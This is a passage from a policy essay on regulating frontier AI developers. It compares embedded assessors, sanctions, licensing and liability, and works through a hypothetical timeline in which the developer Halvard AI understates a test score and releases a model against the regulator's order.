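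The best arrangement probably combines them. A regulator would choose embedded assessors, pay them from the levy on developers, and give them a legal right to stay. The assessors would gather the evidence, and the regulator would decide whether the plan was adequate. Developers could object that this puts outsiders close to their most valuable secrets, so the assessors would need security checks and a waiting period before joining a rival.

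### Sanctions

OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block a release. A developer could also release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the check would be weaker when the agency was busy. Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead of automatic permission to the developer. In June Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

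A middle course, modelled on banks' living wills, would give the developer time to correct its plan and then impose restrictions tied to the fault. Where the fault could lead to a catastrophe, the restriction has to start at once, because a developer could release a dangerous model within a 90-day correction period. A regulator with that power could delay a useful medical or security tool by mistake, so the developer should have a quick appeal. The regulator would use fines for breaches it discovers too late to prevent.

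### Halvard AI from warning to sanction

Halvard's plan sets a warning level at a score of 30% on a test of whether a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. If a model scores 60%, Halvard must hold it back until outside experts have spent 500 hours trying and failing to break its filters.

| Date | Event | What the duty requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A model in training scores 35% | Halvard tells the regulator within 72 hours and starts hiring testers |
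| 1 May | The model scores 55%, and Halvard plans to release it on 15 May after 200 hours of testing | Halvard sends the results to its board and the embedded assessors |
| 6 May | The assessors find that the test allowed one try per task; with ten tries, the score is 70% | They report to the regulator |
| 10 May | The regulator finds the test not credible | Halvard has 30 days to correct the plan and may not release the model |
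| 9 June | Halvard corrects the test but cuts the promise from 500 hours to 200, with no evidence that 200 is enough | The regulator rejects the change and bars Halvard from starting a larger training run |
| 20 June | Halvard releases the model anyway to beat a rival | The regulator orders it to withdraw the model and fines it $300 million, or 3% of revenue |

If the early release earns Halvard an extra $50 million, the fine alone deters it as long as the chance of punishment is above one in six.

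Halvard could appeal, and a court could ask whether the regulator had evidence and gave Halvard a fair chance to reply. The court would not have to choose the right number of hours. The Paris judges in the TotalEnergies case would also have left that choice to the company.

The duty worked only because the assessors could examine the test. An auditor who only checked whether Halvard had followed its plan would have found no breach, because the score of 55% was below the 60% threshold. The withdrawal order would have come too late if Halvard had already published the model's weights.

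### The case against any plan duty

A company can write an excellent risk plan without changing anything else it does. More review won't necessarily fix this, because staff may spend their time satisfying the reviewer instead of looking for dangers the checklist omits. It would help to run unannounced tests and ask engineers what they do when a model fails, but a reviewer with fixed forms and too few experts would probably end up checking paperwork.

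Approval can also make people overconfident. Suppose six of ten plans are adequate, and a reviewer approves all six along with two of the four inadequate ones. An approved plan then has a 75% chance of being adequate, up from 60% before review, which is useful, but a quarter of approved plans are still inadequate. If customers and lawmakers treat approval as proof of safety and drop other precautions, the public could be worse off than with no review.

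Licensing would replace the duty to plan with a ban on training or releasing certain models without permission. It would put the burden of proof on the developer and stop a dangerous model before release, if the test works. It would also give officials great power over a valuable technology. The United States came close to licensing without a licensing law on 12 June 2026, when the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. Bullock says this effectively forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, without due process. A licensing law could at least provide a procedure. But officials would still need to know which safeguards the developer proposes and why they are enough, so licensing would probably require a plan too.

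Liability would let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm they cause, without a regulator having to approve anything. It works well for accidents that a company can afford, but fails for the largest ones. In the earlier example, a disaster destroys Halvard and does $1 trillion of damage to others. Full liability would make the early release unprofitable if Halvard could pay for that damage. Because the disaster would leave the company with nothing to pay with, the release is still worth the risk to its shareholders. Compulsory insurance would make smaller disasters matter more to Halvard, but no single insurer could pay $1 trillion.

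A plan duty can also make liability more effective, because the plan records which dangers the developer knew about and which precautions it rejected. Khan notes that lawmakers would have to decide whether compliance protects a developer from lawsuits or only counts as evidence of care. Full protection would be a mistake while reviewers still approve some bad plans, because it would prevent the victims of those plans from suing the developer.
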